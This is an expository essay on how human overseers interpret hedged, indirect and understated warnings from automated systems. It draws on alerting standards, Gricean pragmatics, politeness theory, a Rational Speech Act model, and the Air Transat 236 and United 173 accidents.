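# How human overseers read hedged and indirect warnings from automated systems

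## What an urgency signal has to convey

Automated systems monitor aircraft, hospital patients, industrial plants and computer networks, but in most of these settings a person still supervises the system and decides what to do when something goes wrong. The system warns this person, the overseer, with a light, a tone, a spoken phrase or a line of text. The overseer then has to judge how urgent the problem is, meaning how soon someone must act to avoid harm, given how bad the harm would be.

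The judgement is easy when a loud voice in a cockpit orders the pilots to pull up. It is much harder when the wording is tentative, when the message gives a bare fact and no instruction, or when a serious danger appears under a mild heading. Do overseers recognise such weak warnings as urgent, and what makes the difference when they do? Suppose a monitoring program sends this to the operator of a plant:

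> Pressure in pump 2 may be slightly outside its usual range; it might be worth a look.

One operator might go to the pump immediately, another might add it to the next maintenance round, and a third might suspect the pressure sensor and order a new one. All three responses are consistent with the wording of the message.

### Four components of a warning

A warning can convey how sure the system is that the problem exists, how bad the outcome would be, how much time is left, and what the person should do. The clearest separation of the four is in OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a data format from a standards body for public alerts about fires, floods, tsunamis and the like. A sender who describes a hazard in this format must fill in one field for certainty, one for severity and one for urgency, and may add a recommended action. (The protocol's "urgency" covers time alone.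 "Immediate" calls for action now, "Expected" for action within the next hour.)

Separate fields allow combinations that ordinary prose tends to blur. A sender can mark a threat as "Possible", which the protocol defines as a probability of about 50% or less, and also as "Extreme" and "Immediate". There is nothing contradictory in that, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *H* the harm if nobody acts, and *C* the cost of acting. If acting prevents the harm, it pays whenever

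*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a burst pump would cost $200,000 and an inspection costs $500. The inspection is worth making if the probability of a burst is above 0.25%. At 5%, which most people would call unlikely, the expected loss is $10,000, twenty times the cost of the inspection. The time left also matters, because if the pump could burst within the hour, an inspection next week could come too late.

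In the message, "may" could express doubt about the reading. "Slightly" describes the size of the deviation, not the size of the harm, and a small change in pressure can precede a large failure. "Usual range" compares the pump with its own past and doesn't indicate where the danger begins. "It might be worth a look" could be a suggestion the operator is free to ignore or a polite request for an immediate inspection. The message contains no information about timing.

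The same hedged warning could describe two quite different situations. In one, a single sensor reads high, a second reads normal, no damage is likely this month, and someone should replace the first sensor at the next service. In the other, both sensors read high, the seal could fail within forty minutes, a failure would cut off the cooling, and someone should shut the pump down. The hedge expresses doubt in the first case but is only a courtesy in the second, and it could also mean that the fault is real but minor.

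According to the OASIS protocol, certainty, severity and urgency together distinguish more emphatic messages from less emphatic ones. Emphasis is a single scale, so a reader who notices only that a message is unemphatic cannot tell which of the three is low and may confuse them. The protocol's own terms overlap, since "Possible" is a grade of certainty and "Moderate" severity is defined as a "possible threat to life or property".

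*Relative Order and Space Allocation of Message Components in Hazard Warning Signs* lists four parts of a printed safety sign: a signal word, the hazard, its consequence and an instruction. That list overlaps only partly with this one. A sign on a fence can leave out the probability and the deadline because the danger it describes is always there, but a system that monitors a changing situation has to include both.

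### Hedged, indirect and understated warnings

A warning can be weak in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A hedged warning contains a word or phrase, such as "may" or "possibly", that weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. An indirect warning is a statement of fact or a question from which the listener has to infer the action. An understated warning suggests less urgency than the situation has, through its wording, colour, sound or place in a ranking. The table gives an example of each from a cockpit, a hospital ward and a software agent, a program that independently carries out computer tasks such as editing files or running commands.

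| | Cockpit | Ward | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "Possible ice on left wing" | A prompt to "consider" rechecking a patient's glucose | "This command may delete files outside the project" |
| Indirect | "SINK RATE" (the direct form is "PULL UP") | "No urine output recorded since 02:00" | "The backup folder is empty. Continue?" |
| Understated | A fuel imbalance advisory during a fuel leak | A yellow, "slightly abnormal" reading for a patient who is getting worse fast | A log entry marked "notice" for the loss of a customer database |

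Some of these examples are real. "SINK RATE" and "PULL UP" are sample displays in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance on cockpit alerts from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The glucose prompt comes from *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which describes software that alerts staff if no glucose measurement follows within an hour of a patient receiving insulin. It is certain that no measurement has reached the system, and "consider" softens only the recommendation. The fuel advisory is also real, and the flight that received it is discussed below. The other examples are invented, though the yellow grade and the "notice" level both exist.

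The three forms often occur together. The pump message is both hedged and indirect, and in the second situation above it is also understated, even though the wording is the same in both. An overseer can spot a hedge by reading the sentence, but has to know something about the danger from another source to spot an understatement.

An indirect warning works when the listener already has a reliable way to get from the stated fact to the right action. The FAA recommends that a cockpit text alert give the general system, the part affected and the nature of the condition, as in "HYD", "L-R" and "FAIL". None of these is an instruction, so the crew knows what to do from a checklist, to which the alert should lead them, or from training. For the few dangers that leave no time for a checklist, the FAA recommends wording that prompts an immediate, almost instinctive correction, with an instruction where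 necessary. By contrast, the plant operator who reads "slightly outside its usual range" may have no reliable way to tell what to do.

### Warning, caution and advisory

Designers often express urgency through a small set of ranked levels. Aviation has the best-known ranking. US certification rules, in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, order cockpit alerts by how urgently the crew must become aware of a condition and how urgently they must respond:

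- A *warning* requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. Its colour is red.
- A *caution* requires immediate awareness and a less urgent response afterwards. Its colour is amber or yellow.
- An *advisory* requires awareness, though not at once, and may require a response later. It can have any colour except red or green.

A caution therefore claims the crew's attention just as fast as a warning does; only the response can wait. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, whereas one is normally enough for an advisory. (Outside this ranking, "warning" keeps its everyday sense here: any message about a possible danger.)

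Medical equipment uses a similar scale of low, medium and high priority. *Re-Sounding Alarms* reports that under the 2020 amendment to the international alarm standard, one note signals low urgency, three notes medium and ten notes high. Colquhoun and colleagues set the priority of their ward alerts by what could happen if nobody responds and how soon it could happen. On the scale they borrow for timing, harm is "immediate" if it can develop faster than a person could usually correct it by hand, and "prompt" if there is usually just enough time to correct it.

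Signal words mean different things in different fields. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), a standard for computer logs, ranks "warning" fifth of eight severity levels, below "error". In that standard, "alert" is the level that demands immediate action, and "notice" means a condition that is normal but significant. An engineer who has spent years scrolling past log warnings has learned nearly the opposite of what a pilot has learned. Designers also can't count on untrained readers to rank the words in the official order. *Signal Words and Signal Icons in Application Control and Information Technology* (Amer and Maris, 2006) cites experiments from 1998 in which people did not take "warning" to signal more hazard than "caution", although the professional standards assumed they would.

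These rankings also leave out certainty. The aviation levels depend on how soon the crew must notice and respond, and the ward priorities depend on outcome and time. When a system has doubtful evidence of a grave danger, its designer can choose the top level, but then many top-level alerts will turn out to be baseless. Choosing a lower level understates the danger, and adding "may" to the text brings back the ambiguity of the pump message.

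### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers score a warning system by comparing its warnings with the problems that actually occurred. A *hit* is a warning about a real problem, a *miss* is a problem without a warning, and a *false alarm* is a warning without a problem. The fourth outcome, no warning and no problem, rarely gets attention. Making a detector more sensitive turns some misses into hits but usually also produces more false alarms.

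The definitions are hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as the problem. The FAA divides what most people would call false alarms into *false alerts*, which come from a failure in the alerting system or its sensor, and *nuisance alerts*, which are inappropriate in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. A hospital monitor sounds when a value crosses a set limit, but *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* points out that the value may still be in the physiological range. The paper calls an alarm "actionable" only if staff intervene against the patient's deterioration within a certain time, so just going to assess the patient doesn't count.

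Suppose the pressure in pump 2 has left its usual range, as the message indicated, but the change is harmless. The message is a hit if it is scored as a report on pressure, but a false alarm if it is scored as a report on danger. Any published false-alarm rate depends on a similar choice about what the messages are taken to report.

### Two ways to misread a signal

Hits and misses describe the system's performance, but the overseer can still read too much or too little urgency into the signal after a hit.

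Air Transat Flight 236 shows both errors within a couple of hours. On 24 August 2001, the Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board when its right engine began to leak fuel. A fuel imbalance advisory appeared on the cockpit display at 05:33, according to the FAA's *Airbus A330-243*. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that within two minutes of discovering the imbalance, the crew had opened a valve and started to move fuel from the left wing to the right, towards the leak. They did not consult the checklist, which listed a leak as a possible cause. GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion*, the Portuguese investigators' final report, records that they turned towards the Azores at 05:45. The fuel ran out before they arrived. The pilots glided for 19 minutes to a landing at Lajes, and everyone survived.

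The fuel imbalance advisory was true and unhedged, but it was indirect, because the crew had to infer both the leak and the right action. It was also badly understated. The investigators wrote that the fuel information came as status text and digital counters, "none of which conveyed a sense of urgency". The advisory correctly reported the imbalance, but as a warning of a leak it was closer to a miss. AVweb's *…But They Saved The Airplane…* quotes the finding that the crew had no "clear, unambiguous indication or warning" of a leak.

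For nearly an hour before the advisory, FlightGlobal reports, the crew was absorbed in unusual but non-critical oil readings and paid less attention to the falling fuel figures than it normally would. This was the opposite error, and it shows that excess urgency about one signal can use up the attention that another one needs. One flight can't show how much the weak advisory, the distraction and the unread checklist each contributed to the outcome.

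Reading too little urgency into a signal is the more obvious danger. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* cites a 2017 survey of medical incidents and near-misses that arose from problems with monitor and equipment alarms. In about 40% of them, the alarm had sounded, so detection alone did not protect those patients. That figure doesn't distinguish staff who misjudged an alarm from staff who never heard it or could not come, so it is at best an upper limit on misreading.

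Reading too much urgency into a signal can do more harm than a wasted trip. The FAA advises designers to hold back an alert if responding to it, or being distracted by it, could create a hazard. It also warns that frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the alerts, so they may ignore a real one (the cry-wolf effect). Ranking every alarm as urgent also creates problems. On the ward monitors in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, an active high-priority alarm keeps related lower-priority alarms from being announced, so ranking one alarm too high can silence another.

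### Where the evidence comes from

Very few studies measure how overseers respond to hedged warnings from machines. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) describes the evidence on how people interpret machine speakers as thin. It cites a review of 51 studies on pragmatics (how context shapes meaning) in human-computer interaction, which found that most of the work evaluates the machine's abilities and neglects the listener. The paper's own experiment comes close, since its 114 participants had to act on spoken alerts under time pressure. But its weak alerts were underspecified, not hedged. They left out a detail that the listener might be able to supply, as when "battery low" omits which of four drones is affected. A listener who can work out which drone is meant may still not know how seriously to take a warning that something "may" be wrong.

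The rest of the evidence is indirect. Theories of implicature (what listeners infer beyond the literal words) and of politeness predict when a softened message will be understood, but they were developed for human conversation. Cockpit recordings capture softened warnings in real emergencies, but also between people. Laboratory experiments measure how people interpret words such as "likely", and how urgent they find different sounds, colours and signal words, usually with nothing at stake. Experiments with machine speakers test whether listeners make the same inferences about a program as about a person. Accident reports, hospital data and the records of AI agents involve real machines and real stakes, but they seldom include a comparison that shows what a plainer warning would have achieved.

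## How people infer meaning from hedged and indirect warnings

The wording of the pump message doesn't make clear how urgent it is, so the operator also has to consider why the sender phrased it that way. Philosophers and linguists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1960s, nearly always between two people. On their accounts, a softened warning can work well as long as the listener is right about why the speaker softened it.

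### Grice's maxims

The philosopher H. P. Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people who talk to each other expect a certain amount of cooperation. Each assumes that the other will make the contribution that the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and put four groups of more specific rules, or maxims, under it:

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the purpose requires. (Grice was less sure about a second rule, to give no more than that.)
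- *Quality*: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

An implicature is something a listener infers because the speaker's words would otherwise break the usual expectations of conversation, such as relevance. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed or had no petrol, so the driver can infer that it is probably open, although the passer-by hasn't said so.

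Many indirect warnings depend on the reader inferring why a fact was mentioned. A program that is about to delete a user's files displays "The backup folder is empty. Continue?" The state of the backup folder is relevant at that moment only because it is a reason to stop. But according to Grice, a listener needs several things to make such an inference, including the ordinary meaning of the words, the conversational maxims, the context, some background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. A user who keeps backups on another server has different background knowledge and sees no reason to stop, and the program may have no way to detect this.

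Hedges often come from a conflict between two of Grice's maxims, to be informative enough and to say only what one has evidence for. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is too vague to be useful. If he is still cooperating, he probably can't be more exact without claiming something he has no evidence for, so the listener infers that he doesn't know the town. If "may" in the pump message has the same origin, the operator should infer that the system has some evidence of a problem but too little to assert it. That could be a good reason to check the pump.

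Saying too little can imply bad news. Grice's best-known example is a reference for a philosophy job in which a tutor praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader knows that the tutor could say more and is expected to, and concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. A terse message from an automated system seldom has this effect, because the overseer can rarely be as sure that the system knows more.

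Recognizing understatement also depends on what the listener already knows. Grice's example is "He was a little intoxicated", said of a man known to have broken up all the furniture. The listener can correct the description because they already know about the damage, but an overseer who learns of it only from the system can't.

### From "may" to "not an emergency"

Hedged warnings are dangerous because of scalar implicature, an inference in which a listener takes a weaker word as a sign that a stronger one does not apply. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the sentence "Some of the students passed the exam." Most people take this to mean that not all of them passed, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. They assume that the speaker is trying to be informative, that she knows all the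 results, and that "all" would have been relevant and more informative.

Applied to the message "There may be a problem with pump 2", the reasoning goes like this:

1. The sender reported a possible problem.
2. "This is an emergency" would have been more informative, and very relevant to someone who can shut the pump down.
3. A cooperative sender who knew of an emergency would have reported it.
4. So the sender doesn't know of an emergency.
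5. If there were an emergency, the sender would know.
6. So there is no emergency.

Step 5 is the weak step because a program that receives only pressure readings might not detect a failing seal, while a plant engineer who has just inspected the pump would probably know about it. Without step 5, the operator can conclude only that the system has no information indicating an emergency, which is much like the conclusion about the friend in France. An operator who goes on to step 6 anyway is treating that lack of information as evidence that there is no emergency.

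The reasoning also involves two scales, because "may" is weaker than "is" in certainty and "problem" is weaker than "emergency" in severity. People draw scalar inferences much more readily from some pairs of words than from others. In a 2016 experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, participants read a short statement by a fictional character and judged whether the character would deny a stronger version of it. Everyone inferred "not always" from "sometimes", but only 4% inferred "not hideous" from "ugly". Participants were also very likely to infer from "success is possible" that success is not certain. A reader of the pump message will therefore probably infer that the system is unsure. It is harder to predict whether the reader will also rule out an emergency, but few readers will if people treat "problem" and "emergency" like "ugly" and "hideous".

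Even for a single pair of words, such as "some" and "all", how strongly people infer "not all" from "some" varies by sentence. Another study that Hu and colleagues draw on took 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. Participants rated how close each sentence was in meaning to a version with "some, but not all". They rated "I like some country music" as nearly equivalent to its longer version, but not a sentence about helping people "to appreciate some of the things that we have here". A designer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of what each hedge implies, because the implication depends on the surrounding sentence and situation.

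As Grice pointed out, the speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause that blocks it. "There may be a problem with pump 2, and the sensors can't rule out a seal failure" contains the same hedge but directly contradicts step 5.

### Reports that count as requests

An overseer who reads the facts correctly must still decide what to do about them. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, discusses sentences in which a speaker means what the words say and something more. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes but is usually meant mainly as a request. An abstract in a bibliography published by John Benjamins calls the request the primary act and the statement the secondary act through which the speaker performs it.

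Only some sentences work as indirect requests. "Can you reach the salt?" works because a request for the salt makes sense only if the other person can reach it. The question is about that condition, so the listener can infer the request with little effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" normally closes the door without being aware of any inference.

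A monitoring report can require many more inferences before someone acts on it. The ward message "No urine output recorded since 02:00" literally describes only a missing entry. A nurse has to infer that the patient may have passed no urine, that this could mean a blocked catheter or failing kidneys, that someone should examine the patient, and that this nurse is expected to do it now. A nurse who believes a colleague emptied the bag and forgot to record it will not infer a medical problem. One who does suspect a medical problem may still assume that the doctor has received the same message and is dealing with it.

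The grammar of a sentence does not determine whether it is a prediction, an order or a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction or an order. Between people, tone of voice and rank usually make clear which is meant. When "Disk will be full in ten minutes" appears on a screen, an administrator has neither cue and could read it as a forecast, a complaint or a request to delete something.

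### Why speakers soften warnings

The standard explanation for why people soften warnings, even when plain words would be safer, is the theory of politeness that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published in 1978. It starts from *face*, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. People want others to approve of them, and they want to act without interference. A warning can threaten both, because it may imply that the hearer has overlooked something and it presses the hearer to change course.

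Speakers choose how openly to make a request that might offend. An engineer who wants a colleague to stop a pump can say so bluntly ("Shut it down") or soften the request ("Sorry to bother you, but might it be worth shutting it down?"). The engineer can also hint ("Pump 2 sounds odd today") or say nothing. A hint lets the speaker later deny having asked for anything, but the hearer can miss the request for the same reason. A course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives the example of saying "It's so hot in here" instead of asking someone to turn on the air conditioning.

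In Brown and Levinson's account, the choice depends on the weight of the threat, *W*, which they write as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. As *W* rises, speakers tend to become less direct. Very urgent warnings are an exception because directness is unlikely to offend, as when someone shouts "Watch out!" to a person about to step in front of a car.

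These two tendencies can conflict in a warning. A graver danger calls for more drastic action, and asking a superior to take drastic action is a large imposition. So the speaker has a reason to be more tactful just when urgency is a reason to be blunt. A listener who expects urgency to make people blunt will think that a polite speaker can't have seen anything serious. That inference is wrong if the speaker is being polite because of their low rank, despite the urgency. Cockpit crews, in which a junior pilot often has to warn a captain, are one place to see how often this happens between people.

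An automated system has no face to save in the ordinary sense, but its hedges may still reflect something other than doubt. The person reading a warning can feel criticised by it, so a designer may write "it might be worth a look" to avoid irritating customers. Hedging can also protect the manufacturer's reputation, which a string of confident false alarms would damage. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it can reproduce the deference of a junior employee.

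A machine's warning can therefore be hedged because the evidence is uncertain, because a designer wanted it to sound tactful, or because the machine learned from hedged text. An overseer can't tell which from the word "might" alone. Experiments discussed below have tested whether people interpret hedges as tact when the speaker is human, but the question is almost entirely unanswered for machines.

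### A model of the listener's reasoning

The *Rational Speech Act* model puts Grice's account in mathematical form. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model's basic form as three layers of reasoning about an utterance *u* and a state of the world *s*.

At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, *L*₀, who believes whatever the words literally mean and nothing else:

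*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × [*u* is true in *s*]

The bracket equals 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener calculates the right-hand side for every state and scales the results to add up to 1. In the basic model, the literal listener starts by treating all states as equally likely.

A speaker, *S*₁, chooses words by predicting their effect on that listener:

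*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(*α* × [log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

The logarithm measures informativeness because it is larger the more strongly the words point the literal listener to the true state. *C*(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying it, and *α* sets how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance.

Finally, a pragmatic listener, *L*₁, reasons backwards from the words to the state that probably led the speaker to choose them:

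*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

The listener's belief in a state is proportional to how likely the state was beforehand multiplied by how likely the speaker would have been to use these words if the state were true.

Scontras and colleagues demonstrate the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who may use only one word to pick out one of the three says "blue". The word literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With *α* = 1 and no costs, the speaker would say "blue" half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

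The same calculation works for a warning system with two messages. "There may be a problem" is true of both urgent and minor faults, while "This is urgent" is true only of urgent ones. Suppose one fault in ten is urgent. With *α* = 1 and no penalty for either message, the model speaker would use the hedge for about a third of urgent faults and all minor ones, so a hedge lowers the chance that the fault is urgent from 0.1 to about 0.036. A more consistent speaker, with *α* = 4, would use the hedge for only about 6% of urgent faults, so a hedge lowers the chance to about 0.006.

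The cost term can undo much of this. If the blunt message has a cost of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), it loses its advantage in informativeness. The speaker then hedges half of all urgent faults, and the probability that a hedged fault is urgent is about 0.05. A listener who doesn't know about the cost will greatly underestimate that probability. The cost could represent the social penalty for bluntness that Brown and Levinson describe, although some later versions of the model treat politeness as a separate aim of the speaker.

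Scontras and colleagues also point out that a listener can draw a pragmatic inference and still think its conclusion is quite likely false. A listener who already had strong reason to expect the blue circle could still consider it the best guess after hearing "blue". Likewise, a hedge can be evidence against an emergency and still leave the chance of one too high to ignore.

In the basic model, the speaker knows the true state, which a monitoring system often doesn't. In a more general version, the speaker has only beliefs and prefers the words that bring the listener's beliefs closest to its own. Such a speaker can use "may" to convey a probability, and the word can be accurate even when the situation is urgent.

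### The same words, opposite actions

An overseer who has records of how a system behaves doesn't need the speaker's half of the model. For example, suppose two systems each report 1,000 faults, of which 100 are urgent. Both hedge 90% of their reports of minor faults. The first hedges only 5% of its reports of urgent faults, while the second hedges 90% of those too. Each check uses 1 unit of resources, and an urgent fault causes a loss of 50 units unless someone checks it.

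| | Plain-speaking system | Habitual hedger |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent faults reported with a hedge | 5 | 90 |
| Minor faults reported with a hedge | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a hedged fault is urgent | 5 ÷ 815 ≈ 0.006 | 90 ÷ 900 = 0.10 |
| Cost of checking every hedged fault | 815 | 900 |
| Cost of ignoring every hedged fault | 250 | 4,500 |

The overseer should act when *p* × *H* > *C*, which here means checking whenever the chance of an urgent fault is above 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02. After a hedged warning from the system that usually speaks plainly, the chance is well below that threshold. After an identical warning from the system that hedges habitually, the chance remains well above it, so the overseer should check only in response to the second system.

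The plain-speaking system's blunt messages are informative too. It reports 95 urgent and 90 minor faults without a hedge, so a blunt message raises the chance of urgency from 0.10 to just over one half. A blunt message from the habitual hedger leaves the chance at 0.10. Its wording carries no information about urgency, so the overseer has only the base rate, the share of all faults that are urgent, to go on. At a base rate of 0.10, that means checking everything. If only one fault in a hundred were urgent, the chance after a hedge would be 0.01, and ignoring the message would be the better policy.

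Ignoring the plain-speaking system's hedges also has a downside, since five urgent faults go unchecked. Ignoring them is still the right choice on average at these costs, but it would be wrong if a missed fault cost 500 units, because the threshold would drop to 0.002.

Few overseers know a system's hedging rates. With the other numbers unchanged, checking is the better policy if a system hedges its warnings about more than roughly 17% of urgent faults. An overseer who can't tell which of the two systems sent the message should check if the chance that it came from the habitual hedger is above about 14%. Missing an urgent fault is so much worse than checking that even a modest suspicion that the sender hedges habitually outweighs the reassurance in a hedge.

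### When the alternatives are unknown

All of this reasoning depends on what the sender could have said but didn't. A colleague who says "may" could have said "emergency", but a program may have no such alternative. Suppose the pump software shows the same hedged message for every pressure deviation, from a drifting sensor to a ruptured pipe. Operators then can't use the word "may" to rule out either an urgent fault or a minor one.

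People draw the inference even when they don't know the alternatives. Hu and colleagues tested whether listeners rely on the alternatives they expect. They used language models to estimate how predictable the stronger word was in phrases such as "intelligent, but not brilliant", and compared the estimates with how often people had drawn the inference in earlier experiments. For "some" and "all", the inference was stronger in sentences where "all" was more predictable. Across 148 different pairs of words, this pattern held reliably only when the researchers also counted words with similar meanings, such as "huge" and "massive" alongside "enormous".

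So listeners seem to reason about stronger ideas without needing a particular word in mind. This evidence is correlational and concerns statements from human speakers with nothing at stake, but it suggests how an overseer could misread a warning. An English speaker would expect a system that has detected a disaster to have some stronger way of saying so. An overseer who reads the pump software's only message may compare it with an imaginary "Danger: shut down now" and feel reassured because the stronger message didn't appear.

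A published ranking of alerts removes part of the problem. A pilot who sees an amber caution knows that the same system can display a red warning, so the absence of a red warning is informative, but only as far as the system can recognise the conditions for one. The crew of Air Transat Flight 236 had no clear warning designed to alert them to a fuel leak, so the absence of one was no evidence against a leak.

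### Are machines cooperative speakers?

Grice thought cooperation extended beyond talk. If someone mending a car needs four screws, he wrote, they expect a helper to hand over four, not two or six. On this view, a monitoring system is a reasonable candidate for a cooperative partner, because people built it to help with a task that the overseer shares. The program may have no goals, but its designers chose its messages to inform someone. Some systems also adapt their wording to the listener. The voice assistant that Das and colleagues tested used a version of the Rational Speech Act model to select which details to omit for each participant, and participants usually inferred the missing details.

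There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. By Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if the speaker thinks the listener can work it out. A threshold alarm has no thoughts about its listener, and its designer was thinking, perhaps years earlier, about a typical operator on a typical day. Grice also attributed people's trust in the maxims partly to habits that they learn in childhood and find hard to break, and a machine has no such history. (He hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who wants to communicate, but wasn't certain that he could.) Das and colleagues also worry that a user may take an omission as a sign that the system has overlooked something, and disregard the message altogether. They cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated its abilities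 highly.

Leaving overseers to infer what a warning means is harder to justify for hedges than for missing details. A briefing or a display can often supply a missing detail, but it seldom explains why a system wrote "may", and an overseer who guesses the reason wrong can make the opposite of the right decision.

But an overseer can learn from a machine's warnings without assuming that the machine is cooperating. The calculation with the two systems needs only the rates at which each one hedges urgent and minor faults, and it would work equally well for a light that flickers more before some failures than others. Assuming cooperation lets an overseer estimate those rates for a human colleague without counting, but for a machine, someone can count them by checking the logs for how many hedged messages concerned urgent faults. The count has to start again whenever the software changes, because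 an update can make a system that rarely hedged do so routinely, while its messages still look the same.

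## What cockpit recordings show about softened warnings between people

Cockpit voice recorders preserve a crew's exact words before an accident, and investigators can usually work out how much danger the crew was in at the time. Comparing the two shows how much a warning understated the danger. These warnings pass between people, but a captain's position is much like that of someone overseeing a machine, because both must decide what to do about problems reported to them.

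### The fuel warnings on United 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. The crew couldn't be sure that the gear had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the pilots checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The engines then ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

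*United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, records that the other two men in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel several times. About 25 minutes before the crash, the captain asked the flight engineer for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of remaining fuel. "Not enough," the engineer replied, adding that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain then had him tell the airline's staff in Portland that the flight would land with about 4,000 pounds.

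A few minutes later the first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the engineer told him 3,000 pounds. The captain sent the engineer to the cabin to check on the preparations. When the engineer returned, he reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said "Okay" and moved on to what they should do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown. When the first officer told him they were going to lose an engine, the captain had to ask why twice before he got the answer "Fuel."

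These warnings are indirect, even though none contains a "may" or a "possibly", because the captain heard a quantity and had to work out for himself that there was no time left. Even "Not enough" came in reply to a request for landing figures, so he could take it as a correction to a calculation. Neither man proposes landing at once in the NTSB's narrative. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* notes that the crew said little about the fuel or how much of it the approach would need, with one exception about 38 minutes into the hold.

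The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain, who was too preoccupied with the gear to respond properly to the low fuel and the crew's remarks. It also faulted the other two, who either had not fully grasped how critical the fuel was or had failed to get their concern across. If they hadn't grasped it, their mild wording accurately reflected what they thought, and training them to speak more bluntly would not have helped.

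### A scale of softness

One crash can't show whether soft wording generally makes a warning more likely to fail. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, looked for a pattern across the transcripts of eight airline accidents, including United 173. They divided the talk into 1,725 speech acts, which are utterances that do something, such as request, report or acknowledge. They then scored these for *mitigation*, the softening of a request or report by hedges, questions or politeness. Their scale has four levels:

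- *Aggravated*: "Listen, close that damn window right now."
- *Direct*: "Close the window."
- *Low mitigation*: "Would you close the window?"
- *High mitigation*: "Please, would you mind closing the window?"

The scale counts questions, verbs such as "might" and "could", indirect phrasing and tags such as "OK?" as mitigation, so it can't distinguish hedged wording from indirect wording. To check its reliability, the researchers had two captains, three first officers and a flight engineer score 31 requests and reports after a short briefing. Their scores matched the researchers' 80.1% of the time, just above the 80% standard the researchers had set.

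Goguen and colleagues formed their hypotheses from two of the transcripts, including United 173, and tested them on the other six before combining the data. They excluded checklists and talk unrelated to the flight. The table gives the combined results. In each row, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics as *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *N* − 2), gives the share of the variation in softness associated with that row's distinction.

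| Softer | More direct | *N* | *p* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a superior | Requests to a subordinate | 254 | 0.022 | 2% |
| Requests before or without a recognised emergency | Requests in a recognised emergency | 278 | 0.0003 | 4% |
| Requests before or without a recognised problem | Requests during a recognised problem | 278 | 0.047 | 1% |
| New topics that nobody took up | New topics that someone took up | 266 | 0.0064 | 2% |
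| Suggestions the captain did not ratify | Suggestions the captain ratified | 62 | 0.008 | 9% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to warnings. A topic failed if no other speaker followed it up, and a suggestion failed if the captain didn't approve it, explicitly or implicitly. Both kinds of failure were associated with softer wording, but the shares are small, so there were probably many soft remarks that succeeded and many direct ones that failed.

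Some of the figures are also shaky. For topics on the six test flights alone, the study prints *t* = 1.65 and *p* = 0.01, which can't both be right, since that value of *t* corresponds to a *p* of about 0.05. The difference between requests to superiors and subordinates did not show up reliably in the two flights that had suggested it (*p* = 0.32). The change in emergencies is the firmest result. (The study's text gives its *p* as 0.003, but 0.0003, from its results table, fits the test statistic.)

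Goguen and colleagues counted an emergency as recognised only once the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. This excluded cases where a first officer had spotted the danger alone and was still trying to get the captain's attention. The study therefore found that crews grew blunter once everyone knew about the danger, when there was less need for a warning, but it doesn't establish that a worried officer speaks bluntly before then.

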